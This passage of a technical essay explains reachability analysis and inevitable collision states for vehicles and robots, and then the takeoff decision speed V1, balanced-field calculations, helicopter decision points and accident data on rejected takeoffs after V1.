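They applied the idea to a robot that cannot see everything around it. Before the robot moves, its planner must make sure that the robot will not be in an inevitable collision state when an obstacle comes into view. A robot approaching a blind corner must therefore go slowly enough to avoid whatever is around the corner.

*The region of inevitable collision*, from Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. With braking at 10 m/s², the region extends about 0.4 metres in front of the wall at 10 km/h and 39 metres at 100 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

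Some fallbacks have to end in a particular place, such as a runway. The calculation then starts from that target *G* and works backwards. The *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the system can be in *G* after a time *T*, even if disturbances such as wind do their worst:

BRS(*G*, *T*) = { *x* : some *u* gives *x*(*T*) in *G* for every disturbance }

A backward reachable *tube* allows arrival at any time up to *T*. The term is confusing because researchers also use it for the states that inevitably end in failure. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives both meanings in one paragraph. The system should be inside the tube under the first meaning and outside it under the second, so a reader has to check which target the calculation started from.

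*Time-to-react* puts the boundary on a clock. A car follows its current plan, and the question is how long it can go on doing so before every way out has gone:

TTR = the largest *t* for which the current plan avoids *F* until *t*, and some *u* from there avoids *F* to the end of the planning horizon

The point of no return is the last moment, in seconds from now, at which any evasive manoeuvre still works. *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, by Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, gives a way to bound it. Once the car has no way out, none can appear later on the same path, so a computer can use binary search. It starts midway between now and the predicted collision and calculates everywhere the car could still go from there without hitting anything. If that set is empty at the end of the time horizon, the computer tries an earlier moment. Otherwise it tries a later one,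 halving the remaining interval each time.

The set is too complicated to calculate exactly, so the paper uses a slightly larger set that contains it. If even the larger set is empty, there is no way out, which gives a latest possible value for TTR. The paper also searches for the latest evasive path that can actually be constructed, which gives an earliest possible value. In one test, a car at 20 m/s approached a stationary obstacle in its lane. The two values were 0.79 and 0.72 seconds, a difference of 1.4 metres at that speed.

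The bounds of 0.72 and 0.79 seconds are close together, but they were calculated for a simplified car. The model lets the car brake at 10 m/s² and swerve at 10 m/s² at the same time, a combined 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres provide. A real car can do no better than the model, so 0.79 seconds is still a valid upper limit, but the last moment for a real car could well be earlier than 0.72 seconds. A human driver who needs a full second to react would already have had no escape manoeuvre available when the test began.

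### When there are too many variables

One number can replace all these yes-or-no questions. Let *h*(*x*) measure how far a state is from failure, with negative values for states that have failed. The *value function* is the smallest margin the system will pass through if the operator acts as well as possible:

*V*(*x*) = max over *u* of [ min over τ of *h*(*x*(τ)) ]

For a driver who wants only to stop, *h* is the distance left to the line. From 60 metres in the amber example, the car stops 7.5 metres short of the line, so *V* is 7.5. From 40 metres, it stops 12.5 metres past the line, so *V* is −12.5. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that the states with *V* ≥ 0 form the largest set that the system can stay in safely, so no method can correctly certify any state outside it as safe. A backup controller can use *V* to decide when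 to step in.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the classical way to calculate *V*, divides the range of each variable into steps and works backwards in time over every combination. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the computing resources needed grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 steps per variable, a car on a straight road (distance and speed) has 10,000 combinations. Two positions and two speeds give 100 million, and six variables give a trillion, which take about four terabytes to store at four bytes each.

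Docking a spacecraft is far beyond that. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) models an approaching craft with 13 variables. The usual 13 are three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rotation rate. A grid with ten steps per variable would have ten trillion points, and ten steps is very coarse for a manoeuvre in which centimetres matter.

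The goal set in that calculation contains the states with a position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate close enough for a successful dock, and the failure set is the target's body plus a safety buffer. Docking is difficult because the craft must come close to the object it must not hit. A neural network replaces the grid and learns an approximate value function. Model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly computes the best controls for a short period ahead, helps train the network. The result is an estimate of the states from which the craft can still dock without touching the target's body. If the goal were instead to reach a safe distance from the target, the same method could map the states from which the craft can still retreat.

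Replacing the grid with a network makes the boundary approximate, and a small error there can mark a state as covered when it isn't. Nobody can check the result against an exact one in 13 dimensions, so I expect a safety case to also need simulations from many states near the boundary.

The time limit *T* also introduces an error. The calculation is too pessimistic about a craft that needs longer than *T* to dock, because it places the craft outside the tube even though it could still succeed. When the question is whether a system can avoid a crash for *T* seconds, a short limit is too optimistic, because the crash may come a second later. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* guaranteed safety for moving robots without a time limit in only two special cases.

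### Worst case or probability

A worst-case calculation assumes that the wind, the road or the other traffic will be as unfavourable as possible within stated bounds. Its guarantee covers everything inside those bounds, but if they are wide, there may be hardly any states from which the fallback is guaranteed to work. If the traffic engineer in the amber example planned for ice, with braking at only 1 m/s², the stopping distance would be 127.5 metres and the yellow alone would have to last 8.5 seconds, while American guidance recommends at most 6.

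Robots in crowds run into the same problem. If any pedestrian might step in front of the robot at any moment, almost every state near people is an inevitable collision state. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that the robot would have to stop and wait too often, so they estimated the probability of a collision from each state instead. They also allowed for the people reacting to the robot, which a strict worst case ignores. A state then counts as covered if some control keeps the probability below a limit α that somebody has chosen:

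{ *x* : some *u* gives P(collision) ≤ α }

*The Safety Shell* (2023) does something similar for automated cars. Its "last safe intervention time" is the time left before the car must make an emergency response to keep every predicted risk below a threshold. If no response would achieve that, the value is set to zero. The value therefore seems to be zero both when the car must act immediately and when it is already too late, and a supervisor would want to know which.

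Planning with probabilities allows useful work in places where planning for the worst case would forbid all movement. But the probabilities depend on the data used to estimate them, and a pedestrian model built from quiet afternoons may be badly wrong when a concert ends. A worst-case bound can also be wrong, but it is easier to check because one observation outside the bound refutes it.

### A short list of manoeuvres

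In every definition above, "some *u*" can be any possible action, but in practice the computer often tries only a few. *CommonRoad-CriMe*, a toolbox for measuring how critical a traffic situation is (Lin and Althoff, 2023), approximates the time-to-react as the largest of time-to-brake, time-to-steer and time-to-kickdown (full acceleration). Each of these is the last moment at which that manoeuvre still works.

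Suppose a car at 20 m/s has a stationary obstacle ahead and must move 2 metres sideways to pass it. Braking at 10 m/s², it can stop in 20 metres. Swerving at 10 m/s², it moves 2 metres sideways in 0.63 seconds and travels 12.6 metres forward. If it can brake and swerve at 10 m/s² at the same time, as in the simplified model of Söntges and colleagues, it travels 10.6 metres forward in that time.

| Manoeuvres the calculation allows | Avoid region begins | Time left from 30 m away |
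|---|---|---|
| Braking | 20 m from the obstacle | 0.50 s |
| Braking or swerving | 12.6 m | 0.87 s |
| Any combination of the two | 10.6 m | 0.97 s |

A short list of manoeuvres makes the avoid region look larger than it is. If C_*M* is the set of states covered by the manoeuvres on a list *M*, and C is the set covered by all possible actions, then C_*M* lies inside C. Adding a manoeuvre to the list can only enlarge C_*M*, while adding a failure can only shrink it.

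For planning, this error is on the safe side, because a route that stays inside C_*M* has a known way out at every point. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) likewise requires any approximation that has to guarantee success to lie inside the true set. But for an emergency brake that should override the driver only when a crash is otherwise unavoidable, the same error could trigger the brake too early. A system that considers only braking would conclude at 20 metres that the driver has no way out, when the driver may be about to steer around the obstacle. Söntges and colleagues therefore wanted the opposite limit, a moment after which no manoeuvre of any kind can work.

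Adding fallbacks to the list helps only if somebody can carry them out. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) surveys the rules researchers use to trigger an emergency swerve. One study starts the swerve when the predicted collision is 0.75 seconds away, and another uses a two-dimensional version of the same measure with a threshold of 5 seconds. In the example above, a trigger at 0.75 seconds leaves about a tenth of a second to spare, which may be enough for a computer but is too short for a person. If a person is driving, the swerve belongs on the list only if the calculation includes their reaction time. At 20 m/s, one second of reaction time moves the edge of the avoid region from 12.6 metres to 32.6.

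## Setting the commit point: takeoff decision speed V1

Because an airline cannot lengthen a runway, it limits the aircraft's weight so that a crew that loses one engine can always either stop on the runway or fly off it. This closes the gap between the two options, as lengthening the amber does at a traffic light. The crew then has a single speed, V1, at which to switch its plan from stopping to taking off.

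V1 is both the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and the lowest at which the takeoff can continue after an engine fails, so the runway has to be long enough for either choice. If the takeoff continues on a dry runway, the airplane has to reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the takeoff distance available.

### Why "decision speed" misleads

Many pilots call V1 the takeoff decision speed, which suggests that they should decide when they reach it. By then the first stopping action has to be under way:

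```
 engine       pilot notices,      first stopping      brakes, throttles and
 fails        decides, moves      action              speedbrakes all set
 -- VEF ----- at least 1 s ------- V1 ----- transition ------->
```

VEF is the speed at which the calculation assumes the engine fails. A pilot who starts to think about the failure only at V1 will start braking above V1. If the runway has no length to spare, an overrun is then "virtually assured", according to the FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*.

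The misleading name came from the FAA. Its *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), a change to the certification rules, traces the history. In 1957 the rules called V1 the critical engine failure speed. In 1978 the FAA changed this to "takeoff decision speed", which could mean either the start or the end of the decision. It dropped the term in 1998, after a commenter on the draft pointed out that V1 is the speed at which the pilot acts.

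The old name, "decision speed", stayed in use. Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, found it in recent publications by the FAA itself, the NTSB and the accident investigators of several other countries. He blamed the official replacement, a 72-word definition too long to use, and petitioned the FAA to adopt "takeoff action speed". Two years later nobody had commented on the petition. He also suspected that the old name contributes to accidents, but his only evidence was that both persist. Airbus' *Control your speed… at take-off* still uses "Decision speed" as a heading, though the text below it advises pilots to decide before reaching V1.

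This confusion occurs at least in pilot training. Albright (2024), a pilot who writes about flying business jets, describes a refresher course around 2016 where the instructor said V1 included a two-second reaction time. The instructor then asked a younger pilot what he would do if several red warnings appeared at V1. The pilot said he would read them, because he had two seconds.

Albright calculates what happens if the pilot of a Gulfstream V with a V1 of 130 knots spends two seconds reading before stopping. The aircraft covers 439 feet in two seconds at that speed, and the certified stopping distance includes that much spare runway. But an aircraft still at takeoff thrust gains about ten knots in that time, and stopping from 140 knots takes about 500 feet more, which uses up the margin. The brakes also have to absorb about 16 percent more energy.

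### Three distances

Before takeoff, the operator compares the runway with three distances, which the FAA's guide defines as follows.

| Distance | What the aircraft does in it |
|---|---|
| All-engine go | Accelerates, lifts off and reaches 35 feet with every engine working. The rule adds 15 percent. |
| Accelerate-go | Accelerates on all engines, loses one at least a second before V1, continues and reaches 35 feet. |
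| Accelerate-stop | Accelerates, has an engine failure or other event at least a second before V1, begins to stop at V1 and comes to rest. |

The takeoff needs at least the longest of these distances. Operators may also count a stopway (a surface beyond the runway where the aircraft can brake) or a clearway (a clear area over which it can climb).

The one second before V1 allows time for the pilot to recognise the failure. Manufacturers measure this recognition time in flight tests, but the pilots know a failure is coming, as they do in the helicopter tests. The calculation therefore uses the measured time or one second, whichever is longer. According to Albright, Gulfstream used 1.25 seconds for the Gulfstream V and one second for the later G450.

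The accelerate-stop distance includes an allowance after V1, equal to the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at that speed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same rule. According to guidance published with EASA's *CS 25.101 General* (2016), the allowance covers differences in how quickly pilots apply the brakes, close the throttles and raise the speedbrakes, the panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. It is not extra time for deciding. If a procedure has more than three such actions, the manufacturer must add one second for each additional action, or two seconds if one crew member has to tell another to do it.

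From 1978 to 1998 the American rule was stricter, because the calculation included two seconds of continued acceleration after V1 before the pilot did anything. The FAA estimated that replacing this with two seconds at constant speed shortened the required runway by 150 feet on average. Critics, including pilots, said the change reduced safety. The FAA answered that the same set of rule changes required manufacturers to allow for worn brakes, which added an average of 150 feet for aircraft with typical steel brakes, and for wet runways, which added 220 feet.

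That answer is sound for the package as a whole, but the critics had a point about dry runways. The FAA noted that worn carbon brakes usually stop an aircraft as well as new ones, so the worn-brake rule usually adds no margin for aircraft that have them. On a dry runway, the package only reduced their margin.

Manufacturers may not count reverse thrust when they calculate stopping distance on a dry runway, under either EASA's rule or the American one in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), although pilots would normally use it. The FAA leaves it out to make up for things the calculation ignores, such as a runway with less grip than the one used in the tests, or brakes still hot from the last landing. The wet-runway calculation already includes the loss of grip, so manufacturers may count reverse thrust there if it is reliable. EASA's guidance allows the reversers to fall short of the recommended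 thrust no more than once in 1,000 selections.

### A runway in numbers

Suppose a twin-engined airliner accelerates at 2.0 m/s² on both engines and 0.9 m/s² on one, and brakes at 3.0 m/s². It lifts off at 75 m/s (146 knots) and needs another 300 metres to reach 35 feet. For simplicity, the engine fails exactly at V1, written *v* here. With the two-second allowance, the accelerate-stop distance is

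*v*²/(2 × 2.0) + 2*v* + *v*²/(2 × 3.0)

and the accelerate-go distance is

*v*²/(2 × 2.0) + (75² − *v*²)/(2 × 0.9) + 300

A higher V1 lengthens the stopping distance, because the aircraft has more speed to lose, but shortens the continued takeoff, because the aircraft spends less of the run on one engine.

| V1 | To stop | To continue | Runway needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 m/s | 1,835 m | 2,173 m | 2,173 m |
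| 67.5 m/s | 2,033 m | 2,033 m | 2,033 m |
| 71 m/s | 2,242 m | 1,885 m | 2,242 m |

The distances are equal at a V1 of 67.5 m/s (131 knots). Pilots call this runway length the *balanced field*, and it is generally the shortest from which the aircraft may take off, because any other V1 makes one of the distances longer.

With the runway fixed, the same formulas give the range of speeds in which each fallback works.

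| Runway | Can stop from speeds up to | Can continue from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 m | 72 m/s | 61 m/s | Overlap, 5.6 s |
| 2,030 m | 67.5 m/s | 67.5 m/s | Handover |
| 1,900 m | 65 m/s | 71 m/s | Gap, 2.7 s |

On the 1,900-metre runway, an aircraft that loses an engine at 68 m/s needs 2,063 metres to stop and 2,012 metres to reach 35 feet, so no choice of V1 helps. A V1 of 65 m/s would require the crew to continue even though the aircraft could not reach 35 feet by the end of the runway, and a V1 of 71 m/s would require them to stop without enough runway.

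A takeoff continued from 68 m/s might still succeed. The aircraft would leave the ground about 190 metres before the end of the runway but cross the end below 35 feet. The FAA's 1998 document mentions that American military standards allow liftoff at the end of the runway after an engine failure. By that standard the aircraft can continue from 63 m/s, and the 1,900-metre runway has no gap. So the gap depends on the civil definition of an acceptable outcome, which includes some clearance over obstacles beyond the runway.

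The model leaves out a good deal:

- Drag increases with speed and jet thrust usually falls, so real acceleration is not constant. Wind and runway slope also change the distances.
- The engine should fail a second before V1. Including that second adds about 37 metres to both distances, so the balanced V1 stays the same and the balanced field grows to about 2,070 metres.
- The all-engine distance can be the longest of the three. Here it is about 1,960 metres with the extra 15 percent, less than the balanced field. That is typical of twins, which lose half their thrust with one engine. A four-engined aircraft loses a quarter, and the all-engine distance usually sets its limit.
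- The aircraft uses up some runway while turning to line up. In 1998 the FAA's rules did not explicitly require operators to subtract this. Losing 30 metres of the balanced runway would open a gap of about 0.6 seconds.

### Cutting weight until the gap closes

The operator using the 1,900-metre runway can reduce the aircraft's weight. A lighter aircraft accelerates faster and lifts off at a lower speed, so both distances are shorter.

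To estimate how much weight must come off, suppose that thrust and braking deceleration stay the same and that the climb to 35 feet still takes 300 metres. Acceleration is inversely proportional to weight, and liftoff speed is proportional to the square root of weight. Cutting the weight by about 4 percent makes both distances 1,900 metres, with a V1 of about 66 m/s. For a 70-tonne aircraft, that is nearly 3 tonnes, or about 28 passengers with their bags.

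For each of the three distances, the operator finds the heaviest weight that satisfies it, then uses the lowest of the three weights. The FAA's guide describes the relationship between weight and V1 as two crossing lines. If V1 is higher, the aircraft can be heavier and still continue after an engine failure, but it must be lighter to stop. The lines meet at the balanced V1, which gives the heaviest weight the runway allows.

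The route largely fixes how much fuel the aircraft needs, so the operator usually has to leave passengers or cargo behind. This loss of payload is why a rule about two seconds of acceleration led to a trade dispute. Most aircraft certified under the stricter 1978 rule were European, and they competed with older American designs that did not have to meet it. A major European manufacturer complained that this was unfair.

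### Where to put V1 in an overlap

Most flights weigh less than the limit, which leaves an overlap. On the 2,300-metre runway it runs from 61 to 72 m/s.

| V1 chosen | Spare runway if the crew stops from V1 | Spare runway if the crew continues |
|---|---|---|
| 61 m/s | about 640 m | almost none |
| 67.5 m/s | 267 m | 267 m |
| 72 m/s | almost none | about 460 m |

Other limits can narrow the range. Airbus explains that V1 must be above the lowest speed at which the rudder can hold the aircraft straight on one engine. It must also be below the speed at which stopping would overload the brakes, and it may not exceed the speed at which the pilot raises the nose.

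The two margins are not equally valuable, because stopping and continuing go wrong in different ways. At limit weight, a large jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet per second, so if the crew starts to stop a second or two late, it runs off the end of the runway at considerable speed. In the worked example, the two-second allowance adds 135 metres, but because the aircraft keeps accelerating, a crew that began to stop only 1.2 seconds late would use all of it and have none left to cover closing the throttles slowly.

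Continuing a takeoff from slightly below V1 is less dangerous than rejecting one from slightly above it. According to the FAA's guide, if an engine fails one second earlier than the calculation assumes and the crew continues, a typical jet crosses the end of the runway at a height of 15 to 30 feet instead of 35. With all engines working, it crosses at about 150 feet. The all-engine figure matters because most overruns after a rejected takeoff began with something other than an engine failure.

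This is an argument for putting V1 in the lower part of the overlap. The FAA accepted a version of it for wet runways in 1998, when it let manufacturers calculate the continued takeoff to a height of 15 feet instead of 35. The lower height allows a lower V1, so crews begin fewer stops at high speed on a slippery surface. But a lower V1 also commits the crew sooner to flying with a fire or a problem they have not identified, though that seems a smaller worry for most failures.

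Airlines generally give crews the balanced-field V1. The FAA's guide notes that few airlines tell crews how much spare runway they have, and it advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain, unless the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. A crew may therefore continue a takeoff it could have stopped. Fixing the commit point in advance is still worthwhile, because nobody can recalculate a stopping distance in the second or two available.

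### Decision points for helicopters

Category A helicopters have a decision point set in the same way, but it combines height and speed because a helicopter can climb straight up.

Suppose a twin-engined helicopter rises vertically from a small clearing. It cannot hover on one engine, but it can fly on one at 40 knots. If an engine fails near the ground, the pilot lands back in the clearing on the remaining engine. If it fails higher up, the pilot lowers the nose and trades height for speed. By the conversion used for the S-300, reaching 40 knots takes 71 feet of height, and the pilot needs some more to stay above the trees.

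Suppose that after an engine failure the pilot can land back from up to 120 feet and fly away from 100 feet or higher. The takeoff decision point belongs somewhere in the 20 feet where both are possible. A heavier load lowers the limit for landing back, because the remaining engine can do less to slow the descent, and raises the height needed to fly away. If the limits become 90 and 110 feet, there is a 20-foot gap where the pilot can do neither, and crossing it takes 2.4 seconds at 500 feet per minute. As on the runway, the operator can reduce the weight until the gap closes. These heights are invented, and manufacturers find the real ones by testing.

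On an approach, the fallbacks come in the opposite order. The helicopter can fly away until it reaches the landing decision point, so it must be able to land safely on the remaining engine by that point. If a safe landing becomes possible earlier, the two fallbacks overlap.

### What the guarantee covers

V1 guarantees a fallback if one engine fails, provided the aircraft's weight and the runway surface match those assumed in the calculation. If either assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the crew sees no sign of this in the cockpit. The rule applies on every flight, however unlikely an engine failure is.

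Weight is the easiest assumption to get wrong. Airbus reports that crews sometimes enter the zero-fuel weight, the aircraft's weight without fuel, instead of the full takeoff weight. The computer then returns speeds that are much too low, and crews seldom question its output. Even if the aircraft in the worked example is only 5 percent heavier than the crew thinks, the balanced runway has a gap of about 3.4 seconds, and a V1 of 67.5 m/s lies inside it.

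The runway surface matters even more. While drafting the 1998 rules, the FAA proposed to count braking on a wet runway as half of braking on a dry one. At a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the example aircraft can stop on its 2,030-metre runway only from speeds up to about 57 m/s, but it cannot continue the takeoff from below 67.5 m/s. For about five seconds between those speeds, it can neither stop nor continue. Reverse thrust and the lower 15-foot requirement would shorten this gap, but a crew using the dry-runway figures would not know about it. A runway change or a takeoff from an intersection also invalidates the figures, and Airbus warns that crews often have to check such late changes while taxiing, when the pilot flying is already busy.

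Other failures need their own commit points. A burst tyre leaves the engines working but reduces braking, and more tyres may burst during the stop. The aircraft can usually still fly, and if it returns to land, it has the whole runway for stopping, whereas a crew rejecting a takeoff at high speed may have as little as 40 percent of it left. In 1991 the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas therefore advised crews not to reject a takeoff for a suspected tyre failure above V1 minus 20 knots. The crew then commits to taking off while an aircraft with sound tyres could still stop.

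## Deciding in time: what late rejected takeoffs and late go-arounds show

After V1, a crew should continue the takeoff unless the aircraft cannot fly. Some crews stop anyway, often because of a burst tyre or a vibration they cannot explain, and many of them run off the end of the runway. Researchers have made two counts of these accidents, with different rules for which to include.

### Two counts

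Manufacturers, airlines and regulators tried to reduce such accidents with the FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994), first released in 1993. In an updated edition of its pilot guide, the FAA counts 97 overruns after rejected takeoffs by Western-built jet airliners between 1959 and 2003. Fifty-seven were accidents, which killed more than 400 people. The other 40 would probably have been accidents too if the ground beyond the runway had been more hazardous.

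About 55 percent of the 97 stops began after V1. The reviewers concluded that in about 52 percent of cases the aircraft could have continued the takeoff and landed later. Only about a fifth of the crews stopped because of an engine failure or engine warning, and more than three quarters of the aircraft had full thrust available. Most were on runways longer than their weight required. Some crews eased off the brakes because the remaining runway looked long enough.

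In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, van Es (2010) of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR) examined whether the training aid had worked. He searched a database of more than 40,000 accidents and serious incidents for cases between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew of a commercial jet or turboprop of at least 5,500 kg began to stop after V1. He found 135 and judged, with hindsight, whether each crew should have stopped. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 72 of the 135 fell in the later period. The other counts below are calculated from van Es's percentages.

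| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and serious incidents | 63 | 72 |
| Crew should have continued | 32 (51%) | 32 (44%) |
| Crew was right to stop | 21 (33%) | 23 (32%) |
| Unknown | 10 (16%) | 17 (24%) |
| Rate per 10 million takeoffs | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The fall from 51 to 44 percent comes almost entirely from the larger number of stops that van Es could not judge. Among those van Es could judge, 60 percent were wrong before the training aid and 58 percent after it.

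More encouragingly, the rate of wrong stops fell from about 0.97 to 0.62 per 10 million takeoffs, because airlines flew far more in the later period. Van Es doesn't credit the training aid alone, since engines, tyres and maintenance may also have improved, and newer aircraft suppress minor warnings during takeoff.

In 89 percent of the later cases, the crew decided to stop only after V1, and in the other 11 percent they decided before V1 but acted after it. The Flight Safety Foundation studied 113 accidents in which an aircraft left the runway during takeoff, and 45 percent involved a stop begun above V1. The Foundation suspected that many pilots are predisposed to stop and overestimate how often an aircraft past V1 cannot fly.

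### The late stops that nobody counts

The aircraft could not stop on the runway in 90 percent of van Es's cases, but he included only accidents and serious incidents. The share of all late stops that end in an overrun may be lower, because a crew that brakes late on a long runway and stops with nothing worse than hot brakes may never appear in such a database.

One late rejected takeoff that caused no damage or injuries is on record because Dutch investigators classed it as a serious incident. On 4 June 2010, a Ryanair Boeing 737 was taking off from Eindhoven when its nose began to rise and swing without pilot input. The first officer closed the throttles at 152 knots, 12 knots above V1. The aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of the 3,000-metre runway, with smoke coming from its brakes.

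The FAA's estimates give a rough idea of how many such cases could be missing. Its guide estimates that there were 143,000 rejected takeoffs up to 2003, about one in 3,000 takeoffs, and that about 2 percent of them began above 120 knots. That makes about 2,900 fast stops, compared with 97 overruns. Nobody knows how many of the fast stops began after V1. If a tenth did, there were about 290 late stops, and the 53 or so that ended in overruns would be about 18 percent of them.

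Takeoffs that continued safely with a burst tyre or a warning light are missing too, because airlines rarely report them outside their own systems. A continued takeoff that failed would be much harder to overlook. The FAA's reviewers found virtually no revenue flights on which the crew chose to continue the takeoff and the aircraft then could not complete it. This finding is better evidence for continuing than the 90 percent figure, because it depends less on which events were reported.

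### Where the seconds go

In 1970, Qantas tested pilots in a simulator without telling them that an engine would fail just before V1. Van Es reports two delays from that study.

| | Under 2 s | 2–4 s | Over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the engine failure to the first call | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| From the first call to the pilot's reaction | 65% | 18% | 17% |

The pilots usually spotted the failure quickly, but in about a third of cases the reaction took another two seconds or more.

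Harris and Khan (2003), at Cranfield University, measured how quickly experienced airline pilots responded to calls to stop at various speeds in a simple Boeing 747 simulator. The average response became faster as speed rose, then slower again near V1 (141 knots). Van Es suggests that pilots need more time as they approach the decision. He also lists five real accidents in which the time from recognising the problem to acting on it ranged from 0.8 to 4 seconds, and was at least 3 seconds in three. Slow reactions help cause accidents, so these times probably overstate how slowly pilots usually react.

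A jet near V1 gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so a crew that needs three seconds to respond to a problem, instead of the one second that certification may assume, must notice it 9 to 18 knots before V1.

On the balanced 2,033-metre runway in the worked example for V1, a crew that takes three seconds to react instead of one begins the stop at 71.5 m/s instead of 67.5. The aircraft then runs off the end of the runway at about 74 knots if the crew uses the whole two-second allowance for closing the throttles and applying the brakes, and at 47 knots if the crew needs none of it. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and operators, gives a similar figure of 50 to 70 knots for a stop begun two seconds late.

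The Qantas timings are more than fifty years old and come from one airline. Van Es recommended that airlines introduce unannounced failures into routine simulator sessions and record how long crews take to decide and react. Those times would also show whether modern cockpits have shortened the delay.

### Fewer reasons to stop as speed rises

Since a crew has so little time near V1, airlines try to settle most of the decision beforehand. They commonly divide the takeoff at 80 or 100 knots. Below that speed the crew stops for any significant problem, because low-speed stops almost never cause accidents. Above it the crew stops only for a few reasons, which according to OPSGROUP are usually engine failure, engine fire, windshear (a sudden change in wind) and an unsafe condition. According to SKYbrary, the call at the dividing speed also lets the pilots check that their airspeed indicators agree,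 and a pilot who doesn't answer it may be incapacitated.

Most modern aircraft also suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots on the takeoff roll until they have climbed to 1,500 feet. This keeps crews from stopping for a trivial fault, and it means they should treat any warning that does appear as important.

The pilot who isn't flying announces V1. If that pilot starts speaking at V1, the other hears it late, so some airlines require the call to be complete by V1. Crews then commit a fraction of a second early, and if an engine has just failed, the aircraft is slightly lower at the end of the runway. An automatic voice removes the variation in timing between pilots. The FAA's guide mentions accidents in which the first officer was flying and the captain made no speed calls.

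Many airlines allow only the captain to reject a takeoff. Boeing recommended this after a 1992 simulator study, in which the least runway remained when the first officer both called for the stop and carried it out. Van Es criticises the evidence because only six trials tested that arrangement and an experienced Boeing captain played the first officer. An airline later ran the test with its own crews, which made Boeing more confident in the recommendation. The rule delays the stop when the first officer is flying, because handing over the controls takes time. At Eindhoven, Ryanair's procedure gave the decision to the captain, but the first officer stopped the aircraft himself just after the captain had taken his hand off the thrust levers, as captains do after V1.

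A briefing can settle doubtful cases before they arise. The FAA's guide suggests that a captain might tell the crew they will continue if they are unsure about an engine failure five knots before V1. If the crew does stop, automatic braking applies full pressure as soon as the pilot closes the throttles.

These measures work best for engine failures, where the crew compares the instruments and the speed with a fixed rule. A bang followed by shaking requires judgement, which pilots get little practice in making. In 1994 the FAA advised airlines to include tyre failures and nuisance alerts in simulator training. Van Es found in 2010 that the training still often presented rejected takeoffs as engine problems, although 82 percent of the late stops since 1994 were made for other reasons. Answers from a few European airline pilots he asked suggested that the training aid was no longer well known.

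### A burst tyre and a jammed elevator

On the night of 19 September 2008, a chartered Learjet 60 was taking off from Columbia, South Carolina, on badly underinflated tyres. AVweb reports that the first tyre failed about 1.5 seconds after V1. The captain rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Both pilots and two of the four passengers died, according to the NTSB.

The tyre failure had also reduced the aircraft's ability to stop. Debris hit sensors and hydraulic lines in the wheel wells (AeroSafety World, 2010), damaging a switch that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground. The aircraft's systems then behaved as if it were in the air and stowed the thrust reversers (AIN, 2010). While the captain was commanding reverse thrust, the engines were pushing the aircraft forward at nearly takeoff power.

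If she had continued, the signal that the aircraft was airborne would soon have been correct, and she could have come back to land with the whole runway ahead of her. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* gives the operator's poor tyre maintenance and the rejection after V1 as the probable cause. According to *LJ60, Columbia SC USA, 2008*, the investigators traced her indecision to weak crew coordination, little experience in command of this type and a lack of assertive leadership. Code7700's *Case Study* quotes her saying in the briefing before takeoff, "we've got plenty of runway".

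The MD-83 with the jammed elevator at Willow Run reached V1 about 5,000 feet along a 7,500-foot runway, and its captain rejected the takeoff much later than the Learjet captain did. But he had already tried to raise the nose and knew the aircraft was not responding, whereas she had to guess from noise and vibration whether hers would fly.

The other pilot at Willow Run also had to decide quickly. He was a check airman, a senior pilot who supervises and examines others, and he could have taken control when the captain rejected the takeoff after V1. Flight Safety Australia's *At the sharp end* quotes the NTSB's finding that the result "could have been catastrophic" if he had. The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* lists his restraint among the factors that helped everyone survive.

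### How wide should the exception be?

The usual rule lets a crew stop after V1 if the aircraft is "unsafe or unable to fly". When the Dutch investigators of the Eindhoven incident asked Boeing what this meant, Boeing answered that an aircraft is unable to fly if there is a reasonable probability that the crew could not control it in the air. It is unsafe to fly if rejecting the takeoff carries significantly less risk than flying. Pilots have a second or two to weigh those probabilities. The investigators objected that the definitions still depend on interpretation. The reason given for not listing specific circumstances was that a list might mislead crews.

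A rule with no exceptions would be faster to apply and would have prevented the 32 wrong stops that van Es counted after 1993. But it would also have required 23 crews to continue when he judged that they were right to stop, and the Willow Run captain would have had to keep accelerating an aircraft that could not lift its nose. The 17 unknown cases could make either group the larger one, so these figures don't show whether a broad exception saves more aircraft than it wrecks.

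A narrower exception would depend on something the crew can observe. Van Es gives two examples of unsafe conditions that fit: the failure of several engines and an aircraft that will not rotate. A bang, a vibration or a single warning light would not qualify. In one of his cases, at Frankfurt, a captain felt the worst vibration of his career and concluded that the aircraft was unsafe to fly. He managed to stop on the runway, and the vibration turned out to come from a burst tyre.

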